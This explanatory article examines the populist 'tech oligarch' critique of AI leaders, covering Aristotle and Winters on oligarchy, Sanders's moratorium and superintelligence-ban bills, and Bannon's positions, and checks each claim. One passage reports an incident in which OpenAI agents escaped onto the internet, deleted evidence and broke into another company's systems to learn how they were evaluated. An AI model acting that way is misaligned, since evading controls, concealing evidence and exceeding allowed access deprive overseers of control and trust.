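# AI company leaders as "tech oligarchs": the populist critique and the industry's response

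## What does it mean to call AI company leaders oligarchs?

Critics in American politics use the label "tech oligarch" for very rich technology owners who, they say, hold political power without having been elected. Since 2025 critics have increasingly applied it to the people who run, finance and supply AI companies. Its best-known users are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont on the left and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, on the right. Bannon prefers the variant "broligarch". The two spoke at the same Washington event in September 2026.

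The people called tech oligarchs hold quite different positions. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mark Zuckerberg co-founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and SpaceX, controls the business that makes the chatbot Grok. Jeff Bezos founded Amazon and Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle; both companies rent out the data centers on which AI runs. Jensen Huang co-founded and heads Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, are mainly investors.

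### Rule by wealth

In *Politics*, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and whose interest they serve. Rule by a few for the common good is an aristocracy. Rule by a few for the wealthy is an oligarchy, which Aristotle classed as a corruption of aristocracy. In his view, people form an oligarchy when they rule because of their wealth, however many of them there are, and oligarchs are few only because the rich are few everywhere. A rich majority in power would therefore not be a democracy, and a poor minority that ruled because it was stronger would not be an oligarchy.

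Some opponents of the label still define oligarchy by the number of rulers. Daily Citizen, a news site of the conservative Christian organization Focus on the Family, objects that oligarchy means rule by any few and that an oligarch need not be rich, and attributes this definition to the Aristotelian tradition. Aristotle considered that definition and rejected it. Modern dictionaries give it more support. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Webster's New World College Dictionary defines an oligarchy as a government in which a few people hold the ruling power, and an oligarch as one of its rulers. But, as the review noted, the people journalists were calling oligarchs held no government posts, as far as anyone knew.

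Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, defines oligarchs by their wealth, whether or not they hold office. His book *Oligarchy* (2011) is the main modern work on the subject. It describes oligarchs as people who command concentrations of material resources so large that they can use them to defend or enhance their own wealth or social position, as quoted in a review in La Vie des idées. Oligarchy is "the politics of wealth defense", their effort to protect their fortunes from redistribution. In a January 2025 NPR interview, published by KALW as *'Oligarchy' is being used more to describe American society*, Winters allowed that an oligarch may spend on other causes, such as abortion policy, and is still using an oligarch's power in doing so.

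Winters also distinguishes oligarchs from elites by the source of their power. His example of an elite in Foro's *Beyond Elites* (2025) is Martin Luther King, who was far more powerful than an ordinary citizen because tens of millions of people admired him. Elected officials get their power from voters, who can take it back. An oligarch's power comes from a fortune that voters did not grant, and the oligarch need not answer to anyone for how it is used. One person can be both an oligarch and an elite, as when a billionaire wins the presidency.

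Winters classifies the United States as a "civil" oligarchy despite its free elections. This is one of four types he distinguishes, based on whether the rich can use violence themselves and whether shared institutions or personal rule shape the political system. The state protects property in a civil oligarchy like the United States, so the very rich don't need private armies or public office. They still hire lawyers, accountants and lobbyists to protect their income from taxes.

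Most scholars of American politics have not accepted this. As Winters acknowledges in *Oligarchy*, the dominant view among them is that a pluralist democracy can hardly be an oligarchy by definition. The reviewer in La Vie des idées objected that people normally use the word, like "monarchy", for the main feature of a political system. Where billionaires get low taxes and not much else, the reviewer would speak only of "oligarchic elements". If a country needs only rich people who guard their wealth to count as an oligarchy, it is hard to see which country would not. Winters now grants part of this. On Democracy Now! in May 2026, he insisted that the United States is "very much a democracy" and an oligarchy at the same time. Most people understand "oligarchy" to mean something stronger, so a critic who says that AI leaders run the country needs more than Winters's definition to show it. The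 reviewer did concede that billionaires who used their money to control public policy beyond taxation might move a democracy toward civil oligarchy, which bears on AI.

### Why populists like the word

In 2004, the political scientist Cas Mudde defined populism as a set of ideas that divides society into two opposed camps, a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should carry out the people's general will. Much of the field has adopted this definition. Mudde calls populism a "thin" ideology because it has little content of its own on taxes or immigration, so politicians can attach it to a left-wing or right-wing program.

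"Oligarch" suits populist criticism of an elite because it already means someone rich and unelected, so a speaker who uses it need not argue separately that the elite lacks a mandate. The word is also pejorative. Daily Citizen notes that until recently, most Americans knew it from the Russians who got rich when Boris Yeltsin sold off Soviet state property in the 1990s. Left-wing speakers can use it to emphasize wealth, and right-wing speakers can use it to emphasize the lack of a mandate.

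The oligarch label also gives people someone to blame. Winters told Foro that people who think "the system" or the market is holding them down have no one to be angry at, whereas oligarchs who openly dominate politics risk becoming targets, and most have understood that visibility is dangerous. Populist speakers need villains, but Winters's theory does not depend on these particular ones. He sees the "tech bros" as the visible part of a far wider group, whose household names were different twenty years ago and will be different again in another twenty.

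### From "tech oligarch" to "broligarch"

The charge is older than the AI boom. In *America's New Oligarchs* (2013), Joel Kotkin, who studies cities, wrote about "tech oligarchs" at a time when 72 percent of Americans had positive feelings about the technology industry, against 30 percent for banking. Others may well have used the phrase earlier. Kotkin complained that Google was worth about five times as much as General Motors but had a quarter as many workers. Facebook had paid no tax in a year when it made more than $1 billion, while its lobbying spending had risen from $351,000 in all of 2010 to $2.45 million in a single quarter of 2013. Three men controlled about two-thirds of the voting stock at Google. Kotkin also worried about privacy, but he did not mention artificial intelligence, and the oligarchs he described were donors to Barack Obama.

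"Broligarch", a blend of "bro" and "oligarch", began as a joke. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *Broligach (bro + oligarch)*, traces "broligarchy" to a windsurfing newsgroup on July 13, 2003, where it meant a small group of friends who control a surf spot. "Broligarch" appears in an April 2010 tweet about college fraternities. The entry *broligarchy* (2024) on Wordorigins, a word-history site, gives a later first example of "broligarchy", a tweet from December 2009.

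The earliest known use of "broligarch" for a technology owner seems to be a tweet from March 23, 2018, listed by Popik, which attached the hashtag #Broligarch to a complaint about Zuckerberg and Facebook users' data. Wordorigins lists a tweet about Musk from two months later. Both came from ordinary users, and older examples may still turn up. The word reached the mainstream press on July 20, 2024, when the journalist Carole Cadwalladr used it in a Guardian article on Thiel and Trump's choice of JD Vance as running mate. Two weeks later, the sociologist Brooke Harrington used it in a headline in The Atlantic. Bannon, who did not coin the word, was using it by the end of January 2025. Cambridge Dictionary added it that August.

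Phipps (2026) calls the term "broligarchy" "undertheorized" and observes that all oligarchies could count as broligarchies, judging by who has belonged to them. In everyday speech, the term means a particular male elite that owns online platforms, and it suggests a boorish masculinity that "oligarch" does not. It therefore suits Musk and Zuckerberg better than Amodei or Huang, whose companies run no social network.

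President Biden (2025) brought the word "oligarchy" into the center of American politics with *'I Want to Warn the Country'*, his farewell address from the Oval Office on January 15, 2025. He said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America", compared it to the robber barons of more than a century earlier, and adapted Dwight Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex into one about a "tech-industrial complex". He named nobody. His examples were a failing press and social media companies that had given up on fact-checking. In a separate passage on AI, he asked for safeguards against new threats to rights, work and security. He linked AI to the oligarchs only loosely, by saying that in the age of AI it matters more than ever that the people govern.

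Five days later, at Trump's inauguration, Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Shou Zi Chew of TikTok sat directly behind the president's family and closer to him than the Cabinet nominees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration* (2025). The executives had also donated heavily to the inaugural fund, the article reported. Such seats usually go to family, past presidents and other honored guests, the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2025), and Trump had presented himself as a champion of the working class. Prospect's *The rise of the broligarchy* (2025) adds Altman, Thiel and Andreessen to the billionaires who showed their support, and describes a spike in online use of "broligarchy" soon afterwards. Amodei, Huang and Ellison do not appear in any of the three accounts, and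 the executives in the scene that fixed the label in public memory were mostly platform owners and retailers.

In *What the Oligarchs Really Want*, a Senate speech of February 11, 2025, Bernie Sanders said that Musk and his fellow oligarchs were waging war on the working class. Later that month he began a national tour called "Fighting Oligarchy", starting in Omaha and Iowa City. His office's announcement, quoted in PoliticusUSA's *Bernie Sanders Launches National Tour To Fight Oligarchy*, described the theme as the takeover of the national government by billionaires and large corporations. The tour, which was not yet about AI, went to working-class districts that Biden had won in 2020 and a Republican had won in 2024. By March 8 it had reached a high school in Warren, Michigan, as Peoples (2025) reported in *At 83 years old, Bernie Sanders is launching a one-man resistance tour*.

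### What changed when the target became AI

By 2026 some writers were using the label for AI leaders in particular. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) uses "the oligarchs" for the people who sell AI to the public and compare objectors to the Luddites, the English workers who opposed power looms. Others still use the label in its wider sense, as Casey Michel does in his book *United States of Oligarchy*, which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Casey Michel on Breaking the Tech Oligarchy's Grip*.

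In 2013 Kotkin complained that technology companies hired too few Americans. Critics now complain that the companies mean to replace workers everywhere, and much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI's charter sets the goal of building systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Amodei has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Both statements appear in *Silicon Rebellion*, a conservative magazine essay from Blaze Media. The AI startup co-founder who wrote it suspects that Altman and Amodei exaggerate because the forecast attracts investors.

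The dispute also became local because data centers draw water and electricity from particular places. Some of the complaints are stronger than others. The Blaze Media essayist puts data centers' share of American freshwater consumption at about 0.2 percent and regards the water issue as essentially fake. He is more concerned about electricity. Data centers used more than 4 percent of the national supply in 2024, though AI accounted for perhaps a fifth of that.

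The older complaints did not involve superintelligence, AI that surpasses human ability in almost every field. Critics of Facebook did not usually argue that the company might wipe out humanity. In the same essay, Bannon calls AI "the central issue of our time" and asks whether the tech bros or the American people will run the country.

The argument connecting all this to oligarchy in the strict sense is about who could resist. Winters estimates that the average member of the Forbes 400 already has 140,000 times the wealth of the median American, while the richest senators of imperial Rome had about 16,000 times that of the average inhabitant. He told Democracy Now! that very few people control AI, and that if it also puts many people out of work, inequality could become extreme enough to destabilize society. Amodei has made a related point from inside the industry, that democracy's balance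 of power depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. If that is right, a fortune made by replacing labor differs from one made in oil or advertising, because it weakens the people who would otherwise push back. The argument depends on AI replacing many workers, which is a forecast.

### Who rejects the label

Andreessen and Thiel see themselves as opponents of Big Tech and centralized power, and they dislike being grouped with Zuckerberg or Altman. Blaze Media's essayist agrees with them on this point, noting that several of the supposed oligarchs are feuding bitterly in public. He belongs to a camp of programmers, founders and investors who want AI models that anyone can run and modify, and who accuse Google, OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety warnings to obtain rules that would shut out competitors. In this camp's view, the large laboratories hold the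 dangerous power.

This is an incomplete reply to the charge of oligarchy. An investor who fights Google can still be immensely rich, spend heavily on politics and answer to no voter. Winters expects oligarchs to disagree about nearly everything except the defense of their wealth. The feuds are stronger evidence against the idea that these men act together. Winters borrows the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that a group's political effectiveness depends on its potential for both control and unity, and their unity on AI policy is doubtful.

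### What would have to be true

The definitions give fairly concrete tests for whether an AI leader is an oligarch. The leader must command concentrated wealth. Winters defines oligarchs by their command of resources, so a chief executive with a modest shareholding might qualify if he can direct the company's money to protect his own position. The leader must also use that wealth in politics, above all to defend it, so a rich man who stays out of politics has the means but does not qualify. Aristotle's stricter view also requires that the wealthy control the government.

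The remaining test, freedom from democratic control, is the hardest to apply because control comes in degrees. Winters recalls that, as a safeguard, people who entered government from business once had to leave their companies behind. Officials also have other means of control. Dispatches recounts that in February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts after the company refused to let its models serve domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government plainly has power over an AI company if it can do that, but it is much less clear whether voters have any say in how the government uses that power or in what the company builds next.

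## What does Bernie Sanders accuse AI company leaders of?

Bernie Sanders accuses the few very rich men who own and run AI companies of deciding the future of AI while voters have almost no say. He has made this case in op-eds, Senate speeches and bills since October 2025. He argues that these men want to replace workers and will keep the gains, and that Congress does nothing because they spend heavily on politics. During 2026 he increasingly accused them of building machines they may be unable to control.

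### A handful of men

In a Senate speech on December 8, 2025, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), Sanders asked who would be in charge of the move to an AI world, and called this perhaps the most important question. He said a handful of the wealthiest people on Earth were currently in charge, naming Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg, Thiel and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. He asked whether they thought they had a divine right to rule. He published nearly the same text as a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*.

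The people Sanders names vary. Ellison had joined the list by February 2026, Altman appears in a Fox News op-ed, and Sanders added the Google co-founder Sergey Brin in June. None of these lists includes Amodei, who runs a leading AI company, or Huang, who supplies the chips. Sanders mostly cites Amodei's statements as evidence. His lists match the ranking of the richest Americans more closely than they match who controls AI models.

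Sanders has good evidence that the people he names are rich and are investing on a huge scale. The findings section of his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* puts Musk's fortune at $826.6 billion and those of Bezos, Zuckerberg and Ellison at more than $200 billion each. In a February 25, 2026 speech, also in the Congressional Record (2026), he said that four companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers that year. He has less evidence about their motives. He asked whether billionaires were investing out of concern for Americans living paycheck to paycheck, and answered, "Maybe, but I don't think so." That is a fair guess about investors in any industry, but it does not establish that these ones want workers to lose their jobs.

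### Replacing workers

Sanders's most quoted figure, that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, comes from *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which his staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labor and pensions published on October 6, 2025. He has since cited its estimates of the share of jobs that could be lost in individual occupations, including 89 percent for fast-food workers, 64 percent for accountants, 47 percent for truck drivers and 40 percent for registered nurses.

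The staff got these figures by asking ChatGPT to predict how AI and automation would affect particular industries, according to The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drily commended the "pioneering use of ChatGPT" in a critique published that week (2025), then listed serious problems with the report and its proposed tax on robots. Sanders called the report "well-researched" on the Senate floor, but it is his weakest evidence. A chatbot can produce a plausible percentage for any occupation without knowing anything about what employers will do, and even if a machine can do a task, using it may not be cheaper, legal or acceptable to customers.

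Sanders relies more on the executives' own predictions. "Let's hear from the owners," he told the Senate in February. He cited Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Gates's that humans "won't be needed for most things". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, expected AI to fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders allowed that they might be exaggerating, but he sometimes exaggerates too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had called the AI revolution ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two figures to get "100 times the impact", although the speed of a change doesn't increase its size.

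In his Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders wrote that "AI oligarchs" want to replace workers in general. The two texts he cited are better evidence of what the executives expect than of what they want. One is Amodei's remark that AI is "a general labor substitute for humans", which is a forecast. The other is the goal in OpenAI's charter of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Sanders is right that OpenAI is pursuing this goal, but he calls it the company's mission and omits its stated purpose. Those words are the charter's definition of artificial general intelligence, and the mission it sets out is to ensure that such AI benefits all of humanity.

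Sanders's Amazon example has a similar flaw. He says Bezos plans to replace at least 600,000 workers with robots. The New York Times reported in October 2025, based on internal documents, that Amazon hoped automation would let it avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033 while its sales doubled. Amazon was not planning to dismiss 600,000 people, though the difference may not matter much to someone looking for warehouse work. Bezos had also stepped down as chief executive in 2021.

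Most economists who have looked for job displacement by AI in employment data have so far found little. The Budget Lab at Yale, working with the Brookings Institution, compared the mix of occupations in the American workforce before and after ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption by the autumn of 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists reported that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though they saw hints that companies were hiring fewer young people into those occupations.

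Sanders's best data is on young workers. He cites a Stanford paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which used payroll records and found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. The decline is relative to less exposed workers, after allowing for what was happening at each firm. Sanders included the word "relative" in his Senate speech but omitted it from his Fox News op-ed, where he described the finding as a 16 percent fall. The paper also found that employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. Other economists suspect that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom explain part of the decline.

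Given this evidence, Sanders cannot yet point to mass job losses. But the evidence doesn't refute a forecast about the 2030s, and models have improved a great deal since the economists collected their data. Some of the predictions he quotes can be checked soon, including Suleyman's 18-month forecast, which runs out in August 2027.

### Who gains

Sanders expects the owners to take the profits because, he says, that is what happened before. According to his staff's report, productivity has risen 150 percent and corporate profits more than 370 percent since 1973, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. He also compares AI with the trade deals of the 1990s. Business leaders said those deals would create jobs, but in his view companies used them to move factories to countries with lower wages. He wrote for Fox News that a business that installs AI could cut its labor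 costs by 80 to 90 percent, and that robots do not need health care or form unions. He also asked what happens to Social Security and Medicare if workers stop paying into them.

The size of the gap between productivity and pay depends on the measure. Weekly wages leave out benefits such as employer-paid health insurance, and the choice of price index changes the result a lot, but few economists deny that profits and top incomes have grown faster than ordinary pay. History is still only a partial guide, because governments can change who receives the gains, as Sanders's own remedies assume.

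Sanders told the Senate on June 22, 2026 that the wealthiest people on Earth had "stolen" the work of millions, because AI companies trained their models on material such as books, songs, journalism, computer code and social media posts without permission or payment (Congressional Record, 2026). This is a moral argument for his plan for the public to own half of the largest AI companies. Courts have been deciding case by case whether training on copyrighted work is theft, and much of what Sanders lists, such as old scientific research, belongs to nobody.

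### Money and Congress

Sanders blames money in politics for Congress's failure to act on AI. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, published in the Wall Street Journal in April 2026, he wrote that the AI industry had already spent more than $185 million to make sure that government does nothing. In the June speech he blamed "a corrupt campaign finance system" for Congress not having passed one significant law on AI. That claim is nearly true. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers sexual deepfakes, but Congress had passed nothing on jobs or on the safety of advanced models.

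The spending and the inaction are both real, but Sanders infers the link between them. Congress has other reasons not to act, since members disagree about much milder rules and President Trump opposes most of them. Sanders said in December 2025 that Trump was trying to block state AI laws "on behalf of his Big Tech billionaire backers". By September 2026, however, Trump's resistance to federal oversight had put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). That disagreement doesn't disprove Sanders's accusation, because an industry can ask for rules in public while paying to defeat particular ones.

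### From jobs to human survival

The staff report of October 2025 was about work and wages. A month later Sanders held a public discussion at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In the December speech, Sanders said Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders raised the loss of human control last in a long list of concerns, after privacy, teenagers' friendships with chatbots, electricity and robot soldiers. He illustrated it with HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

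Sanders claims no technical expertise and relies on Hinton's authority. "I failed physics in college," he told the Senate in February. He added that even the people who build AI do not fully understand how it makes decisions. The findings of his March bill include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. In the April op-ed, he also cited Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Hinton's estimate is an expert's personal judgment. Nobody has a method for calculating this probability, and other experts put it far higher or close to zero.

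In August, Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reminding each company of its promise to stop or delay work if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic had made its promise in 2023 and the others in 2025. The companies had tied these promises to particular danger thresholds, and they would judge for themselves whether a model had crossed one.

In *Pause AI Development NOW*, a September 3, 2026 post, Sanders described an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet, which the company had meant to prevent. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages, deleted evidence, and broke into another company's computers to find out how they were being evaluated. According to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The company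 itself said its agents could now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

This is much stronger evidence than a forecast because it concerns what AI systems did. But Sanders goes beyond it when he says that AI company leaders "acknowledge that they are losing control". The people he quotes said that AI systems are hard to control, or that development might outrun human understanding. The agents were also trying to complete a set of nearly impossible tasks, which is quite different from trying to seize power, though Ajeya Cotra, an investigator quoted in the post, felt that the incident was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

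On December 2, 2026, Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. The declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders said he was "increasingly terrified", according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). He conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". His argument therefore no longer depends on the danger being likely, only on its being possible and serious enough. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) described this approach as a political playbook for the 2028 presidential race, built around human survival.

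The new charge does not fit easily with the old one, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would leave the oligarchs with little power and threaten Musk as well as his warehouse workers. Sanders connects the two by arguing that a few unelected people are taking the risk, whether of mass unemployment or extinction, and everyone else has to bear the consequences.

### The data center moratorium

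Sanders announced the moratorium bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York on March 25, 2026. It would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. Its definition of an AI data center covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

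Building could resume only after Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Policies prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive government subsidies.
- They create union jobs, and the communities around them can refuse them.

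The moratorium could not end until a law actually prevented job displacement, and Congress would have to end it expressly. Such a law would be one of the most ambitious in American history, though Sanders calls the moratorium a reasonable pause. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, and hardly any country has them.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, including Rashida Tlaib, Jim McGovern and Dan Goldman. The Associated Press had reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026), and it has not become law. Some communities have already passed their own moratoriums. Sanders put the number at more than 50 in June, although his office had said more than 100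 in March.

### The ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the technology itself. Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026 with Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they unveiled the bill on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

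The two sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the systems that nobody could develop or deploy in two ways. The first definition covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the first definition includes systems that only match human performance, the ban would cover more than superintelligence. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might already count as artificial general intelligence. A regulator who took the summary literally might have to ban products already on sale.

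The bill would ban superintelligence, and it would pause work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also covers "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also reports that the new department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

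The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. He is also due to chair the health and labor committee again, where he could hold hearings. In March he demanded that Bezos testify there about replacing workers with robots. Even if Congress passed the bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

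### Objections and allies

Trump's objection is about China. Speaking at the United Nations the week the bill came out, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was well ahead. Sanders replies that nobody should win a race to eliminate millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet, and he wants an agreement with Beijing. But both bills would bind American companies before an agreement existed. The moratorium bill's findings cite Hassabis and Amodei as supporters of a pause, but each had said he would support one if other countries slowed down too, a condition the bill does not meet. The export ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but it would do less to stop China from training models on the hardware it already has.

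Some people who share Sanders's fears think he goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he called for "a more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban.

Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in the House, is one of Sanders's closest allies on the subject. At a joint appearance in California in February, Khanna spoke of a "new gilded age" run by tech billionaires, the Guardian reported in *'Slow this thing down'*. When Sanders unveiled the ban, Khanna made a more modest call for basic inspections and safety standards agreed with China. Union leaders support Sanders mainly on jobs. In April, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers joined him at a press conference, which Shapero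 covered in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Fain, like Sanders, compared the promises about AI to those made for the North American Free Trade Agreement.

Other critics on the left distrust the warnings of extinction. Sanders often cites the open letter of March 2023 in which Musk and more than 1,000 others asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two fellow AI researchers replied that the letter's imagined future dangers drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few hands. Sanders makes all these complaints too, so he and the four researchers disagree about whether the extinction warnings help or hinder the rest of the case.

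Sanders's partners do not all give those warnings the same weight. When his office announced the moratorium in March, it listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products threaten. In June, Ocasio-Cortez's House office used almost the same sentence for her version of the bill in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), but with "long-term economic and social stability" instead of "the future of humanity."

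## What does Steve Bannon accuse them of, and where does he part from Sanders?

Steve Bannon agrees with Sanders that a few very rich men are replacing workers and imposing risks on the public. He also accuses them of being disloyal to the country, holding self-government in contempt and wanting to turn human beings into something else. Bannon was a Goldman Sachs banker and ran the right-wing site Breitbart News before he joined Trump's first White House. He now hosts War Room, a podcast that runs 22 hours a week and draws many of Trump's most committed supporters. He holds no office, so he has to work through Trump and Republicans in Congress.

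### Late converts to Trump

Three days before Trump's second inauguration, Bannon learned during his show that the ceremony would move indoors because of the cold. He suspected that somebody was protecting the Silicon Valley oligarchs, who were "too tender", until his producer read a post in which Trump took responsibility for the decision. Inskeep (2025) described the scene in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win* and interviewed Bannon for NPR after the show.

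Bannon told Inskeep that there are two sets of oligarchs, the Wall Street financiers he calls "the lords of easy money" and the owners of Silicon Valley. In his account, Wall Street and the Democratic Party created the second set, and Democrats had no problem with the Silicon Valley owners until those owners "flipped and surrendered after we won". He says Musk switched sides a little earlier because he could read the polls, and Zuckerberg, Bezos and Andreessen followed once the outcome was settled.

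This criticism is fair to Zuckerberg and Bezos, who endorsed nobody in 2024 and courted Trump after the election, but not to Andreessen, who endorsed Trump that July.

Bannon concluded that the billionaires behind Trump at the inauguration were trophies, there because Trump and his movement "broke them". Sanders has often cited the same scene as proof that billionaires had taken over the government. By December 2025 Bannon sounded closer to Sanders. He called the administration's alliance with technology companies "crony capitalism" and a trap for Trump, according to AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* (2025), which summarizes an Axios report. He predicted the tech bros would be the first to "jump ship" when the midterm campaign turned ugly.

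Bannon objects to only some uses of private fortunes in politics. Speaking to Inskeep, he praised Musk for backing Trump in 2024, for planning to cut the federal bureaucracy, and for what Musk could do to centrist governments in Europe with "unlimited cash" and a social media platform. Breitbart grew with money from the hedge fund billionaire Robert Mercer. Sanders wants to limit what any billionaire can spend on politics.

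### Workers and self-government

Bannon's quarrel with Musk broke out in December 2024 over H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign workers. Musk argued that the country had too few excellent engineers and should recruit like a winning sports team. Bannon replied that the jobs should go to citizens. Trump had proposed giving foreign graduates of American colleges a green card with their diploma, but Bannon wanted to give them an exit visa and a month to leave. When Inskeep pointed out that Trump had sided with Musk, Bannon answered, "Let's see how that plays out." In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, so Bannon got part of what he wanted.

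Bannon sees AI as a second threat to the same workers. In *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published in 2025 by The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, he predicted that entry-level administrative and technical jobs would disappear before blue-collar ones. Sanders's best evidence shows roughly the same pattern.

Bannon uses "techno-feudalism" to describe the owners' political outlook. He told Inskeep that the Silicon Valley oligarchs reject "the underlying tenets of self-governance". The term usually means that technology owners rule over dependent users and workers as lords once ruled over serfs. The left-wing Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis popularized it in a 2023 book about platforms that collect rent.

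The best evidence for this is a 2009 essay in which Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, but one man's views don't establish what a whole industry believes. Amodei worries publicly about AI weakening democracy, and the companies' leaders disagree about how much power governments should have over them.

### Transhumanism

Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. War Room gave the subject its own editor, Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023). Allen treats transhumanism as a rival religion, whose believers expect machines to bring salvation and even immortality. He thinks the merger of people and machines has already begun, with the smartphone.

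Bannon made a similar charge while Biden was president. In remarks transcribed by Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, he said the people funding "human 2.0" talked about saving children but really wanted to be immortal. He also borrowed the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white populations through immigration, and said the people they meant to replace were *Homo sapiens*.

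He gave the more careful version at Harvard, telling The Harvard Salient that AI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design are converging and will soon make it possible to enhance human beings. He expected at least a third of the population to accept enhancement. If 10 percent of parents start enhancing their children, he argued, others will follow against their own convictions because they fear their children will lose out. Bannon usually holds that culture shapes politics, but here he thinks only regulation would work.

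This argument is stronger than his claim about immortality because it does not depend on anyone's motives. The claim about motives has some support. Musk's company Neuralink put its first chip in a human brain in January 2024, to help a paralyzed man, and Musk has said he eventually wants such implants to let people keep up with AI. Altman has invested in a company that hopes to lengthen human life. But the big spending on AI is going into models and data centers that investors expect to sell to businesses, and they would have that reason to invest even if none of them wanted to live forever.

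Much of Bannon's audience objects to AI on religious grounds. Many conservative Christians regard it as a "false god", according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). "We are summoning the demon," Bannon says in Blaze Media's essay. Musk used almost the same words about AI in 2014.

### Public risk, private gain

Bannon traces his populism to the 2008 financial crisis. He told The Harvard Salient that his father had held AT&T shares for decades, then sold them after a television commentator advised viewers who needed cash to get out of the market. Meanwhile, the government let Goldman Sachs become a bank holding company, so it could borrow cheaply from the Federal Reserve and lend at a profit.

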